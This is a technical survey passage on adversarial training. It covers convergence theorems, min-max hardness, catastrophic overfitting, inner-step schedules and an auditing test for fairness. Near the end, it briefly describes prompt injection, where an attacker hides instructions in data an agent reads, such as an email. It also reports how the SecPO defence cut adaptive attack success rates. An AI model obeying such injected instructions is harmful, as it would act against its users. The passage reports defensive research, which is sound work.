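In the last row, the theorem does not rule out a gradient of length 2.2, however long training lasts. To lower that figure to 0.05, the inner search would have to reduce the stationarity gap to 0.0001.

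### When the concavity assumption fails

Assuming strong concavity rules out trapping. In the one-dimensional example without a penalty, a search that ends at x = 1 has a stationarity gap of zero, so the formula would give a distance of zero from the maximiser, but the true distance is 2.

The strong concavity assumption is also false for any ReLU network trained with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is convex in the raw scores, and those scores are linear in the input within any region where no ReLU switches on or off. The loss is therefore convex in such a region and cannot be strongly concave there. Every perturbation set with positive volume contains such a region. Wang and colleagues cite Sinha's work in support of the assumption, but Sinha's argument depends on a penalty that Wang's objective lacks.

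A fixed step budget does not guarantee any particular δ either. Wang's algorithm stops each search when its gap reaches a target or after K steps, so some points may miss the target. If the loss were strongly concave, ordinary gradient steps of a suitable size would bring the gap as low as desired. PGD's fixed-size sign steps might not, because they can overshoot the maximum.

Later papers have used the same assumption. *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) adopts it "for tractability of analysis" when spreading training across several machines. The paper's bound contains terms for the number of steps, the batch size and the rounding of gradients sent between machines, plus an inner error that does not shrink with T. This error is measured by the length of the loss gradient at the returned point, which is a poor measure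 when the input has a hard limit. At the true maximiser of the one-dimensional example, the slope is −3.3, so an exact solution would be assigned a large error.

In their ImageNet experiments, Zhang and colleagues used either four PGD steps or one FGSM step without checking the inner error. The resulting networks had almost identical accuracies under AutoAttack (36.04% and 36.02%), although four-step training gave higher accuracy on ordinary images (63.75% against 58.02%). We can't use the theorem to predict these results because nobody knows the inner error in either case.

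*Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) increases the number of inner steps as training proceeds. Its theorem also assumes strong concavity and has a floor of 5L_θx²δ², but it defines δ as the largest distance between a returned point and the original input. A better search therefore does not necessarily lower the floor, and may raise it by moving further from the input. So the theorem does not explain why adding steps later in training should help.

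### Assuming a small shortfall instead

A convergence theorem can do without concavity if the search always returns a loss close to the true maximum. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, prove one for smooth losses. Suppose that the returned loss is at most s below the maximum, and that M limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. Then for any other parameters θ′, the worst-case loss φ of an example satisfies

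$$\phi(\theta')\;\ge\;f(\theta',x^K)\;\ge\;\phi(\theta)-s+\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x^K)^{\top}(\theta'-\theta)-\frac{M}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first inequality holds because the worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss on any single input. The second follows from the limit M and the assumption that f(θ, xᴷ) is at least φ(θ) − s. A single near-maximiser therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss for every choice of parameters. This extends the subgradient argument for convex losses in the previous section, and neither argument requires every training step to lower the worst-case loss.

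Since φ can have kinks, Jin and colleagues measure progress on a smoothed version of it, called the Moreau envelope:

$$\tilde\phi(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\big\{\phi(\theta')+M\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2^2\big\}$$

If φ is |θ|, the envelope equals Mθ² near zero. Its gradient shrinks smoothly as θ approaches the minimum, whereas the slope of |θ| stays at 1 or −1 until θ reaches the minimum. In general, a small envelope gradient at θ means that φ has a nearly stationary point near θ.

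For a training step chosen at random, the expected squared gradient of the envelope is at most a term that falls as 1/√T plus a constant 4Ms, where s is the shortfall. With M = 5, the constant is 0.2 for a shortfall of 0.01 and 12 for a shortfall of 0.6, the trapping loss in the one-dimensional example.

This floor covers trapping as well as truncation, because s is the whole shortfall. But a trainer cannot measure s without knowing the maximum, whereas computing the stationarity gap takes only one more gradient. The gap suffices in Wang's theorem only because strong concavity ensures that a small gap implies a small shortfall.

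### Guarantees relative to the attack

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) avoids assumptions about the shortfall by bounding a different loss. The attack A can be any rule that takes the current parameters and an example and returns a point in the perturbation set. Φ_A(θ) is the average loss at the points A returns, and it never exceeds the true worst-case loss Φ(θ).

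For a sufficiently wide ReLU network, they prove that with high probability

$$\min_{t\le T}\Phi_A(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_{\theta\in B}\Phi(\theta)+e$$

where B is a small region around the random initial parameters, e is any chosen accuracy, and T is large enough for that accuracy. Training stays inside B because each update ends with a projection back onto it. The left-hand side is the loss at the attack's own points, at the best step of training. The right-hand side is the lowest true worst-case loss of any network in B, plus e. The theorem does not bound the true worst-case loss of the network that training produces.

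The proof borrows an idea from online learning, which studies how to choose well when the loss function changes at every round. Let Φₜ(θ) be the average loss of a network with parameters θ at the points A returned at step t, so that Φₜ(θₜ) = Φ_A(θₜ). Close to initialisation, the output of a very wide network is almost linear in its parameters, which makes each Φₜ almost convex. Gradient descent then does nearly as well, on average, as any fixed choice of parameters in B. Comparing it with θ°, the parameters in B with the lowest true worst-case loss, gives

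$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\Phi_t(\theta_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t}\Phi_t(\theta^{\circ})+e\;\le\;\Phi(\theta^{\circ})+e$$

The last step holds because no point in the perturbation set can have a higher loss than the worst one. The argument holds even if A does not find a maximum or raise the loss.

This generality also limits what the theorem can show about robustness. If A returns the original input, the theorem describes ordinary training. If A is K-step PGD, the theorem covers K-step PGD with the same settings, but not a longer search or a different starting point. Gao and colleagues write in their abstract that adversarial training "finds a robust classifier". This holds for the attack used in training, and would extend to every attack only if A found points close to the true maximum.

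The required width is also far beyond practical networks. It grows in proportion to H¹⁶/e⁷, where H is the number of layers, so halving e multiplies it by 128 and doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536. The guarantee is useful only if B contains a network with a low worst-case loss. Gao and colleagues prove that such networks exist, but their proof requires a width that is generally exponential in the input dimension, and they describe this part as qualitative guidance.

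Bounding the loss at the points an algorithm returns is still sound if the conclusion is limited to those points. The fairness test described later defines its statistic in a similar way.

### Local solutions and their limits

One could also settle for a local solution of the min-max problem, but it is not obvious how to define one. One candidate is a local Nash equilibrium, a pair (θ*, x*) at which neither the trainer nor the attacker can gain by making a small change while the other makes none. Jin and colleagues argue that this definition is wrong for adversarial training because the attacker sees the model before choosing an input.

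They propose the local minimax point, which lets the attacker respond. For every sufficiently small distance r, and for all θ within r of θ* and x within r of x*, it must satisfy

$$f(\theta^*,x)\;\le\;f(\theta^*,x^*)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert x'-x^*\rVert\le h(r)}f(\theta,x')$$

where h(r) is some distance that shrinks to zero along with r. For example, let f = −θ² + 5θx − x². At (0, 0), the trainer could lower the loss by changing θ if x stayed at zero, so the point is not a local Nash equilibrium. If the attacker responds by setting x equal to θ, however, the loss becomes 3θ², which is never below its original value of zero. The point is therefore a local minimax point.

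Distance limits the attacker's response here, whereas the algorithm limits it in Gao's theorem. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) describes the trainer at such a point as doing "infinitesimal robust optimization". The model withstands very small moves away from x*, but a much worse input may exist elsewhere in the perturbation set.

Local minimax points do not always exist, and the true solution need not be one. Jin and colleagues give the example f = 0.2θx − cos x, with x between −2π and 2π. The worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the attacker can choose either x = π or x = −π. The gradient with respect to θ is about 0.63 at x = π and −0.63 at x = −π. The gradients with respect to θ and x both vanish only at θ = 0, x = 0, where x minimises the loss instead of maximising it. A search for points where both gradients vanish would therefore reject both true solutions.

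Jin and colleagues connect local minimax points to gradient descent ascent, a simple algorithm that alternates between lowering the loss in θ and raising it in x. As the number of ascent steps per descent step grows without limit and the steps become very small, the algorithm's stable points are the same as the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. With a fixed number of ascent steps, the algorithm can converge to other points or miss some local minimax points. The result doesn't transfer directly to the usual form of adversarial training, which restarts the inner search for each batch instead of continuing from the previous x.

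Finding even an approximate local solution is hard in the worst case. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium.

Their proof needed constraints that link the two players, so that the choices open to one depend on what the other does. Such links can themselves make the problem hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that when the two players have different constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even if the objective is linear in each player's choice. Adversarial training has no such link, because the changes the attacker may make don't depend on the model's parameters.

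*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) closed this gap by proving that the problem stays PPAD-hard when each player has a separate constraint set, even if the sets form a hypercube. An image's perturbation set is also a hypercube when each pixel has the same limit. Like the NP-hardness results described earlier, these theorems concern the hardest functions and do not show that training an ordinary network is hard.

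### Models with an exact inner solution

For some simple models, a formula gives the inner maximum, so any remaining difficulty must come from the outer problem. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study logistic regression with labels y of 1 or −1 and weights w. The best attack moves every feature by the full ε against the correct label. This lowers that label's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst-case loss is

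$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w^{\top}x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}\big)$$

The loss is convex in x, so this model breaks Wang's concavity assumption even though its inner problem is trivial.

Feng and Paudice assume that some linear classifier labels every allowed input correctly. Full-batch gradient descent with any constant learning rate then turns w towards the direction with the largest robust margin. The error in direction after t steps is of order ln ln t / ln t, and they give a dataset on which the error approaches exactly that ratio. The ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.12 after a trillion.

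The loss also converges on any one dataset, at a rate of roughly 1/t, but no rate holds for all datasets. For any ε below 2 and any T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice construct a single-example dataset on which the loss after T steps stays above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the learning rate. On the same dataset, the loss rises infinitely many times if training continues forever. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, a well-chosen constant learning rate reduces the loss to order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors, and the loss eventually stops rising.

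Their example has one large feature and a huge number of tiny ones, all smaller than ε. The first training step gives each tiny feature a slightly positive weight. The attacker can more than reverse those features, so the next step pushes their weights below zero, and the weights keep changing sign after that. Each weight has little effect, but together they outweigh the progress on the large feature. The example rules out a universal rate, but it uses about 1.6 billion features for T = 100, so it doesn't show that realistic datasets behave this way.

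Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, finds a related difficulty when training uses one random example at a time. The theory covers models whose output depends on the input only through a weighted sum, with data drawn from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions. The attacker may move the input a straight-line distance of up to ε, which can change the weighted sum by at most ε‖w‖₂. For least squares, if r is the error before the attack, the worst-case loss is

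$$\tfrac12\big(|r|+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2\big)^2$$

With this formula, Sabelli derives equations that predict the whole course of training as the number of features grows. For least squares with a single Gaussian class, no constant learning rate guarantees steady movement towards the minimiser, whereas such a rate does exist for ordinary least squares without label noise. This is probably because every example has zero loss at the ordinary solution, so the random gradients vanish there. Under attack the loss stays positive, so individual examples keep changing the weights. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression, which is least squares with an added penalty on large weights.

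Deep networks have no such formula, so Feng and Paudice study them experimentally with FGSM and PGD. They track sharpness, the largest upward curvature of the training loss as θ changes. When ordinary networks train on CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent, sharpness typically rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and stays near that value. Above that level, a gradient step may not lower even a fixed loss. In adversarial training, sharpness also rises at first but then tends to fall. Small random changes to the training data did not reproduce the fall, so it seems to depend on the attack. Lower sharpness should make training steps more reliable at the inputs the attack has already found. But Feng and Paudice hold those inputs fixed when they measure sharpness, so a low value does not ensure that the next step will lower the worst-case loss.

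## How many inner steps training needs

A better inner solution makes the trained model more robust only up to a point, which on CIFAR-10 seems to come after four or five steps of PGD. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained one kind of network with between 1 and 16 inner steps. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, made a similar comparison at two perturbation sizes. The table gives robust accuracy, which Qin and colleagues measured under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn, and Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measured under AutoAttack. ε is on the 0–255 scale.

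| Inner steps in training | Qin and colleagues, ε = 8 | Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, ε = 8 | Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | – | – |
| 2 | 0.0% | 44.12% | 16.49% |
| 4 | 45.91% | – | – |
| 5 | – | 45.46% | 22.27% |
| 8 | 46.03% | – | – |
| 10 | – | 45.38% | 22.62% |
| 16 | 46.14% | – | – |

Adding steps beyond four or five changed robust accuracy by less than half a point, but going from five to ten lengthened training from 28 to 50 minutes.

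The result of training with two steps depends on the set-up. Qin's network had no robustness, while Tsiligkaridis and Roberts lost about one point at ε = 8 and six at ε = 16. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts started from a network already trained on ordinary images and trained it for only 30 epochs (passes through the data), which may have helped. Ye and colleagues' two-step network fell in between, with 31.70% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 13.36% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss.

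The number of steps needed also varies between datasets. On MNIST, Ye and colleagues measured 68.07% robust accuracy after training with 10 steps, 85.23% with 20 and 90.56% with 40. MNIST perturbation sets are usually much wider than CIFAR-10 ones, so a short search with small steps may not reach the edge of the set.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with one inner step can suddenly lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against the one-step attack stays high while accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and tested it after every epoch. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The network still resisted FGSM, so the training loss did not show the collapse.

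A one-step attack can fail because the model is robust, or because the loss curves so sharply that the step overshoots. FGSM assumes that the loss keeps the slope it has at the starting point. Suppose that along the path from the original input, x = 0, to the point FGSM returns, x = 1, the loss is

$$f(x)=0.2+10x(1-x)$$

The loss at x = 0 is 0.2 and its slope is 10, so a linear forecast gives a loss of 10.2 at x = 1. The actual loss there is also 0.2, which is so low that training hardly changes the model. At x = 0.5, however, the loss is 2.7, which is high enough to guarantee an error when there are ten classes. A search with steps of 0.25 reaches that point in two steps.

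*SORA* reports this kind of curvature in real networks. After a collapse, FGSM accuracy was unexpectedly high for some step sizes, such as 6 on the 0–255 scale, but dropped sharply for others, such as 2. *SORA* calls this "epsilon overfitting", because the model has learned to resist particular perturbation sizes and not the whole perturbation set. Some inputs that FGSM returns have a lower loss than the original images, and training on them tends to distort the loss surface further.

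Qin and colleagues measured the distortion by how far the loss departs from its linear forecast:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_xL(x)\big|$$

In the example above, γ is 10 along the path. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found values around 10 in networks trained with one or two steps, and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more. They searched for the maximum in the formula using 50 steps, so the true values may be higher.

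When γ is small, a longer search has little to gain. Started at the original input, FGSM finds the exact maximum of the linear forecast. The true loss differs from the forecast by at most γ, both at the point FGSM returns and at the true maximiser, so

$$f^{*}-f_{\text{FGSM}}\le2\gamma$$

With γ = 0.1, FGSM comes within 0.2 of the highest loss, but with γ = 10 the bound is useless. Multi-step training therefore tends to produce networks on which one step would find almost as high a loss as several steps, but one-step training can produce networks on which this fails.

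### Random starts, gradient alignment and local linearity

The simplest remedy is to start FGSM at a random point in the perturbation set, as *Fast is better than free* proposed. N-FGSM, a later variant that *SORA* describes, adds more noise and does not clip the result back to the set. Gradient alignment instead adds a penalty to the training loss when gradients at different points in the set differ in direction. This discourages curvature directly, but it requires differentiating through a gradient, which takes time.

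The table compares AutoAttack accuracies for these methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The second column, which includes the spread across runs, comes from a benchmark whose results Pan reproduces.

| Training | Tsiligkaridis and Roberts | Benchmark in Pan |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 35.97% | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| N-FGSM | – | 47.77 ± 0.41% |
| FGSM, gradient alignment | 36.42% | 47.99 ± 0.62% |
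| Multi-step PGD | 45.38% (10 steps) | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | – | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

Gradient alignment did much worse than PGD in one comparison and better in the other. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts had to lower its learning rate to get good accuracy, and it took 31.8 minutes, longer than five-step PGD. In the benchmark, the large spread for random starts suggests they did not always prevent collapse. Averaging the weights during training raised PGD's robust accuracy by six points, far more than either set of CIFAR-10 experiments gained by going beyond five steps.

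Qin and colleagues' local linearity regulariser (LLR) changes the inner search to look for the point where a linear approximation of the loss is furthest from the true loss. Training then reduces that error, γ. A version that penalised only γ and used two inner steps kept 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, where two-step adversarial training kept none. On ImageNet at ε = 4, two-step LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy in 7 hours, against 39.7% in 36 hours for 30-step adversarial training. The advantage disappeared at ε = 16, where LLR used ten steps and reached 6.1%, against 6.3% for adversarial training. Its accuracy on ordinary images was also 13 points lower.

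### Collapse as weight drift

Pan asks why training does not recover from a collapse. Every 100 batches, the program saved the network's current weights and their exponential moving average, a running average that counts recent values most. As one network collapsed over 100 batches, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. A network using the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under the same attack.

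Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the current values, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss never varied by more than 7.5%, but after the collapse the network lost 69–77% of its robustness along the same path. Because the loss is nearly flat along this path, its gradient barely pushes the weights back.

The proposed remedy resets the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this rule with a one-step method that penalises differences between the model's outputs on original and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, compared with none of four with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as multi-step PGD with averaged weights, and took about half as long as PGD training.

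Four runs are weak evidence that the reset prevents collapse. As Pan acknowledges, they are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%, and the reset was triggered in only one of them. When the threshold in that run was 10 points instead of 8, the reset came an epoch too late and the network finished at 7.94%. The method also fails with plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

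The method still needs a multi-step search, but only once per epoch, on 1,000 validation images. A weaker check would have been misleading, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse.

### Adapting the step size in SORA

*SORA* keeps the single step but adjusts its length to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. If the loss is quadratic, the best step size along p is

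$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{1-p^{\top}g'/\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

In the example above, a step of 0.25 reduces the slope from 10 to 5. The formula gives 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which is exactly where the loss peaks. If the slope has not fallen, there is no sign of a peak, so the method takes the longest step it allows.

Computing g′ adds almost no work, because training already runs a backward pass at the attacked input to update the weights. To avoid attacking the same batch twice, *SORA* uses a running average of the ratio from earlier batches for the next batch. It fixes the numerator at 0.02 on the 0–1 pixel scale and caps the step at 2ε. It then draws a separate step size between zero and α* for each colour value of each pixel.

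*SORA*'s clearest success is on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which other fast methods often fail. It kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 0.42% for plain FGSM. The baselines used settings from earlier papers, but a further search found no settings that worked well on both PathMNIST and datasets such as CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, the lead over N-FGSM was smaller, 18.56% to 15.52%.

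In an ablation on PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step size lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random draws lowered it only to 45.35%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the right step size rather than varying it at random. On CIFAR-10, the rule set the step size to its maximum almost throughout, so adaptation can have contributed little there.

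The two 2026 accounts are compatible. *SORA* describes how the loss surface bends around each input, and Pan describes how the weights change and why training does not reverse the change. Both also report a short advance warning. In *SORA*, the directions of g and g′ began to agree less about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. Pan saw the FGSM and PGD directions diverge over 200–300 batches before the collapse.

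### Weak attacks first, strong attacks later

Wang and colleagues tested more inner steps on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer network. Raising K from 10 to 40, with steps of ε/6, hardly changed the final model's robustness. With 20 steps, step size mattered more, and ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust models. The losses at the returned points were almost the same for every step size, but ε/2 and ε/4 left more stationarity gaps near zero.

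They also found that the gaps were much smaller at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so the inner search converged most easily early in training. They suspected that such strong attacks did harm at that stage. To test this, they used FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs and PGD for the rest, and the final model was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. In Pan's experiments on a different network, plain FGSM collapsed at around epoch 20, so a much longer FGSM phase could be risky.

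Their full method makes the change gradual. At epoch t, each search stops when its stationarity gap reaches

$$c_t=\max\big(0.5\,(1-t/100),\,0\big)$$

or after ten steps. The target is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100 on. Their convergence theorem covers this algorithm under assumptions that ReLU networks do not meet, so the case for it rests on experiments.

| Network and training | Ordinary images | FGSM | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
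|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, standard | 66.31% | 48.65% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight layers, scheduled | 72.17% | 52.81% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide network, standard | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide network, scheduled | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The gains shrink as the attacks get stronger. On the wide network, the schedule gained 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD and 0.5 under Carlini–Wagner. The lowest figure in each row is the tightest upper bound on true robust accuracy. By that measure, the schedule gained 0.9 points on the small network and 1.5 on the wide one.

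### Stopping soon after an error

Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), deliberately stops the search early. It runs PGD until the model first misclassifies the input, then takes up to τ more steps. If no error appears, the search uses its full budget of K steps. Setting τ = 0 stops the search at the first error, and τ = K gives ordinary PGD.

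Stopping early is meant to find the lowest-loss input that the network misclassifies by at least a small margin ρ. Zhang and colleagues argue that the highest-loss inputs can lie deep among the ordinary examples of another class, which makes it hard for a network to fit both. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, 20-step PGD heavily mixed the two classes' outputs in a late layer, while stopping at the first error left them largely separate. This rule also increases the number of steps automatically as training proceeds, because an untrained network makes errors after few steps and a more robust one after more.

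An upper bound on the true error under attack supports the method. The bound is the sum of the ordinary loss and a second term. If the perturbation set contains misclassified inputs, the second term is the lowest loss among them, plus ρ. Otherwise, it is the highest loss in the set. The argument requires a loss that is at least 1 at every error, such as rescaled cross-entropy, so that even the lowest loss at a misclassified input is no smaller than the error it bounds.

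This bound is tighter than one that always uses the highest loss. But calculating it requires knowing whether a misclassified input exists, and PGD may miss one. A tighter bound on a given model's error also doesn't show that training on that bound will produce a better model.

Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy on ordinary images with competitive robustness. Ye and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off when they compared several methods on one CIFAR-10 network. Their own method, Amata, raises K steadily from 2 to 10 during training and shrinks the steps so that their total length stays at 20 on the 0–255 scale, which is enough to cross the perturbation set at ε = 8.

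| Training | Ordinary images | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 85.27% | 47.31% | 51.73% | 23,108 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 89.30% | 41.34% | 41.16% | 14,586 |
| Wang's schedule | 85.29% | 47.75% | 47.70% | 26,127 |
| Amata, 2 to 10 steps | 85.52% | 47.62% | 52.94% | 14,309 |

Friendly training lost about six points of robustness and gained four points of accuracy on ordinary images, using the lower of the two attack results for each method. Ye and colleagues think its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that the loss on them is too small for effective training. A larger τ would move the examples further past the boundary but save less time.

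The two schedules were within half a point of ten-step PGD on the same measure. Wang's schedule took 13% longer than PGD, while Amata took 38% less time. These results support using fewer steps early in training to save time, but they give little reason to expect a more robust model. None of the comparisons in the table used AutoAttack, which might reduce the small gains.

### Why a schedule might help

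Ye and colleagues motivate their schedule with a loss that has one parameter θ and one input x:

$$\ell(\theta,x)=\frac{\theta^2}{2}-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\theta^2+1}$$

The attacker's best choice is x = θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2 and training should move θ towards zero. As θ falls from 2 to 0, the peak in x becomes sharper and the optimal step size, (θ² + 1)/2, falls from 2.5 to 0.5. Since the step size times K is fixed, K rises fivefold.

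But with ordinary gradient steps, a single step of that size reaches the peak exactly for any θ. The example therefore supports using smaller steps as training proceeds, and K rises only because the schedule fixes the total length of the steps.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts choose K based on the network's behaviour. Their inner search, Frank–Wolfe, moves each pixel's perturbation part of the way towards +ε or −ε, depending on the sign of the pixel's gradient. With two equally weighted steps, the perturbation reaches the limit if the gradient keeps its sign and returns to zero if the sign changes. If a share s of the pixels change sign, the L2 norm of the whole perturbation is √(1 − s) of its maximum, or about 0.89 when s is 20%.

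The program checks this ratio on the first few batches of each epoch. If the average is above a threshold, the gradient is changing little along the path, so the program halves K. Otherwise it adds two steps. In these experiments, networks that had collapsed always had more than 30% sign changes, while robust ones had as few as 10%. The check detected a collapse even though the two-step attack fooled the network only 16% of the time.

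At ε = 8, the adaptive method reached 45.09% accuracy under AutoAttack after 16.9 minutes of training, nearly matching the 45.38% that ten-step PGD reached in 49.8 minutes. But fixed two-step PGD reached 44.12% in 15.3 minutes, so adapting the number of steps gained only about one percentage point in that setting.

### Language models

Adversarial training is harder for language models because text consists of separate tokens, which a gradient step cannot change slightly. Searching over tokens often takes too much compute to repeat throughout training, as *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Many methods therefore search in the embedding space, where each token is a list of numbers, or use latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations inside the model.

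Their numbers of inner steps are similar to those used for images. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses 10 steps on the token embeddings of GPT-2 Small. For latent adversarial training, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 8 steps and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16. Both perturb the network in four places.

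*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) uses only two inner steps to train a 20-billion-parameter model that also takes images, and gives efficiency as the reason. Each step changes a pixel by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale. In the run with ε = 12, two steps therefore cover at most a third of the distance from the original image to the edge of the perturbation set.

More steps would not necessarily fix the weaknesses of these searches. The worst point in embedding or activation space may not correspond to any text an attacker could write. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) also notes that each inner search returns a single perturbation, which can induce only one kind of harmful behaviour for a given prompt. It proposes optimising several perturbations together so that they produce different behaviours, much as Danskin's Descent Direction uses several maximisers.

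*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) searches over real text instead. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained on fixed, simulated injections. Attacks of that kind rarely succeeded against it, but the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

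During training, Chen and colleagues have one language model propose injections and another score the results. They refine the proposals over several rounds and train on the strongest of 240 candidates. Training on these injections reduced the success rates of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign, and a new training loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. With both changes, an attacker allowed 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo benchmark tasks, down from 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Their model performed about as well as the undefended one on ordinary tasks.

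## A fairness test built on a search stopped at a fixed time

A trainer who stops the inner search early can check for harm afterwards by running stronger attacks on the finished model, but an auditor's test has to be trustworthy without a later check. Its null hypothesis is that the model is fair enough. The auditor has to limit the Type I error rate (the chance of rejecting that hypothesis when it is true), usually to 5%. The test's power is its chance of rejecting the hypothesis when it is false.

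To set the Type I error rate, the auditor needs the test statistic's sampling distribution, which is how the statistic varies from one set of records to another. If the theory gives the distribution of the maximum but the program stops before reaching it, the test is calibrated for a different statistic from the one the auditor reports.

Suppose an exact search would multiply a record's loss by 1.50 on average, and a stopped search multiplies it by 1.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.60 across records. With 100 records, the stopped search's 95% confidence interval contains 1.50 only about 9% of the time. With 10,000 records it almost never does, because more data only narrows the interval around 1.30.

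Maity and colleagues observe that work on training usually ignores this problem. An auditor can avoid it by making the maximum computable or by testing a quantity the stopped search computes.

### Exact maxima on a finite set of records

Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, made the maximum computable by assuming that only finitely many different records can occur. Let pᵢ be the share of the audit data with record i, and ℓᵢ the model's loss on it. The auditor moves a share qᵢⱼ of the data from record i to record j, at a cost cᵢⱼ equal to the squared fair distance between them. Labels must stay the same. The statistic is the largest increase in average loss within a total budget ρ:

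$$\psi(p)=\max_{q\ge0}\sum_{i,j}q_{ij}(\ell_j-\ell_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,j}q_{ij}c_{ij}\le\rho,\quad\sum_jq_{ij}=p_i$$

This is a linear program because the objective and all the constraints are linear in the shares moved. Every local maximum is therefore global, and standard solvers find one. The auditor needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

Even an exact maximum can have a sampling distribution that is far from normal. Suppose a share p of the records can each move to a counterpart whose loss is higher by 1, at a cost of 1, and no other move raises the loss. Then ψ is the smaller of p and ρ. If the true p equals ρ, the share in the sample exceeds ρ about half the time, and the statistic is then exactly ρ. Otherwise it falls below ρ. Its errors are therefore zero about half the time and follow the left half of a bell curve the rest of the time.

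Xue and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The dual of the linear program is a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. If the dual has one solution, the statistic's error is approximately normal in large samples. If it has several, the error behaves like the minimum of several correlated normal variables, and a normal approximation can be wrong.

The ordinary bootstrap can also fail here. It estimates the sampling distribution by repeatedly drawing n records with replacement from the n in the audit data and recomputing the statistic each time. In the example, the share in the audit data usually lies slightly to one side of ρ, by about as much as the shares in the resamples vary, so the estimated distribution depends on which side it is. Drawing only m records, with m much smaller than n, makes the shares in the resamples vary by much more than that offset. Xue and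 colleagues prove that this works in the limit if m grows with n while m/n shrinks to zero.

The test was applied to a logistic regression that predicts which criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset will reoffend. Two people who differed only in race or gender were at distance zero, and all other pairs were infinitely far apart. Every permitted move therefore covers zero distance, so the budget has no effect. With errors scored as 0 or 1, the statistic becomes the share of people whom the model classifies correctly but would misclassify if their race or gender were different.

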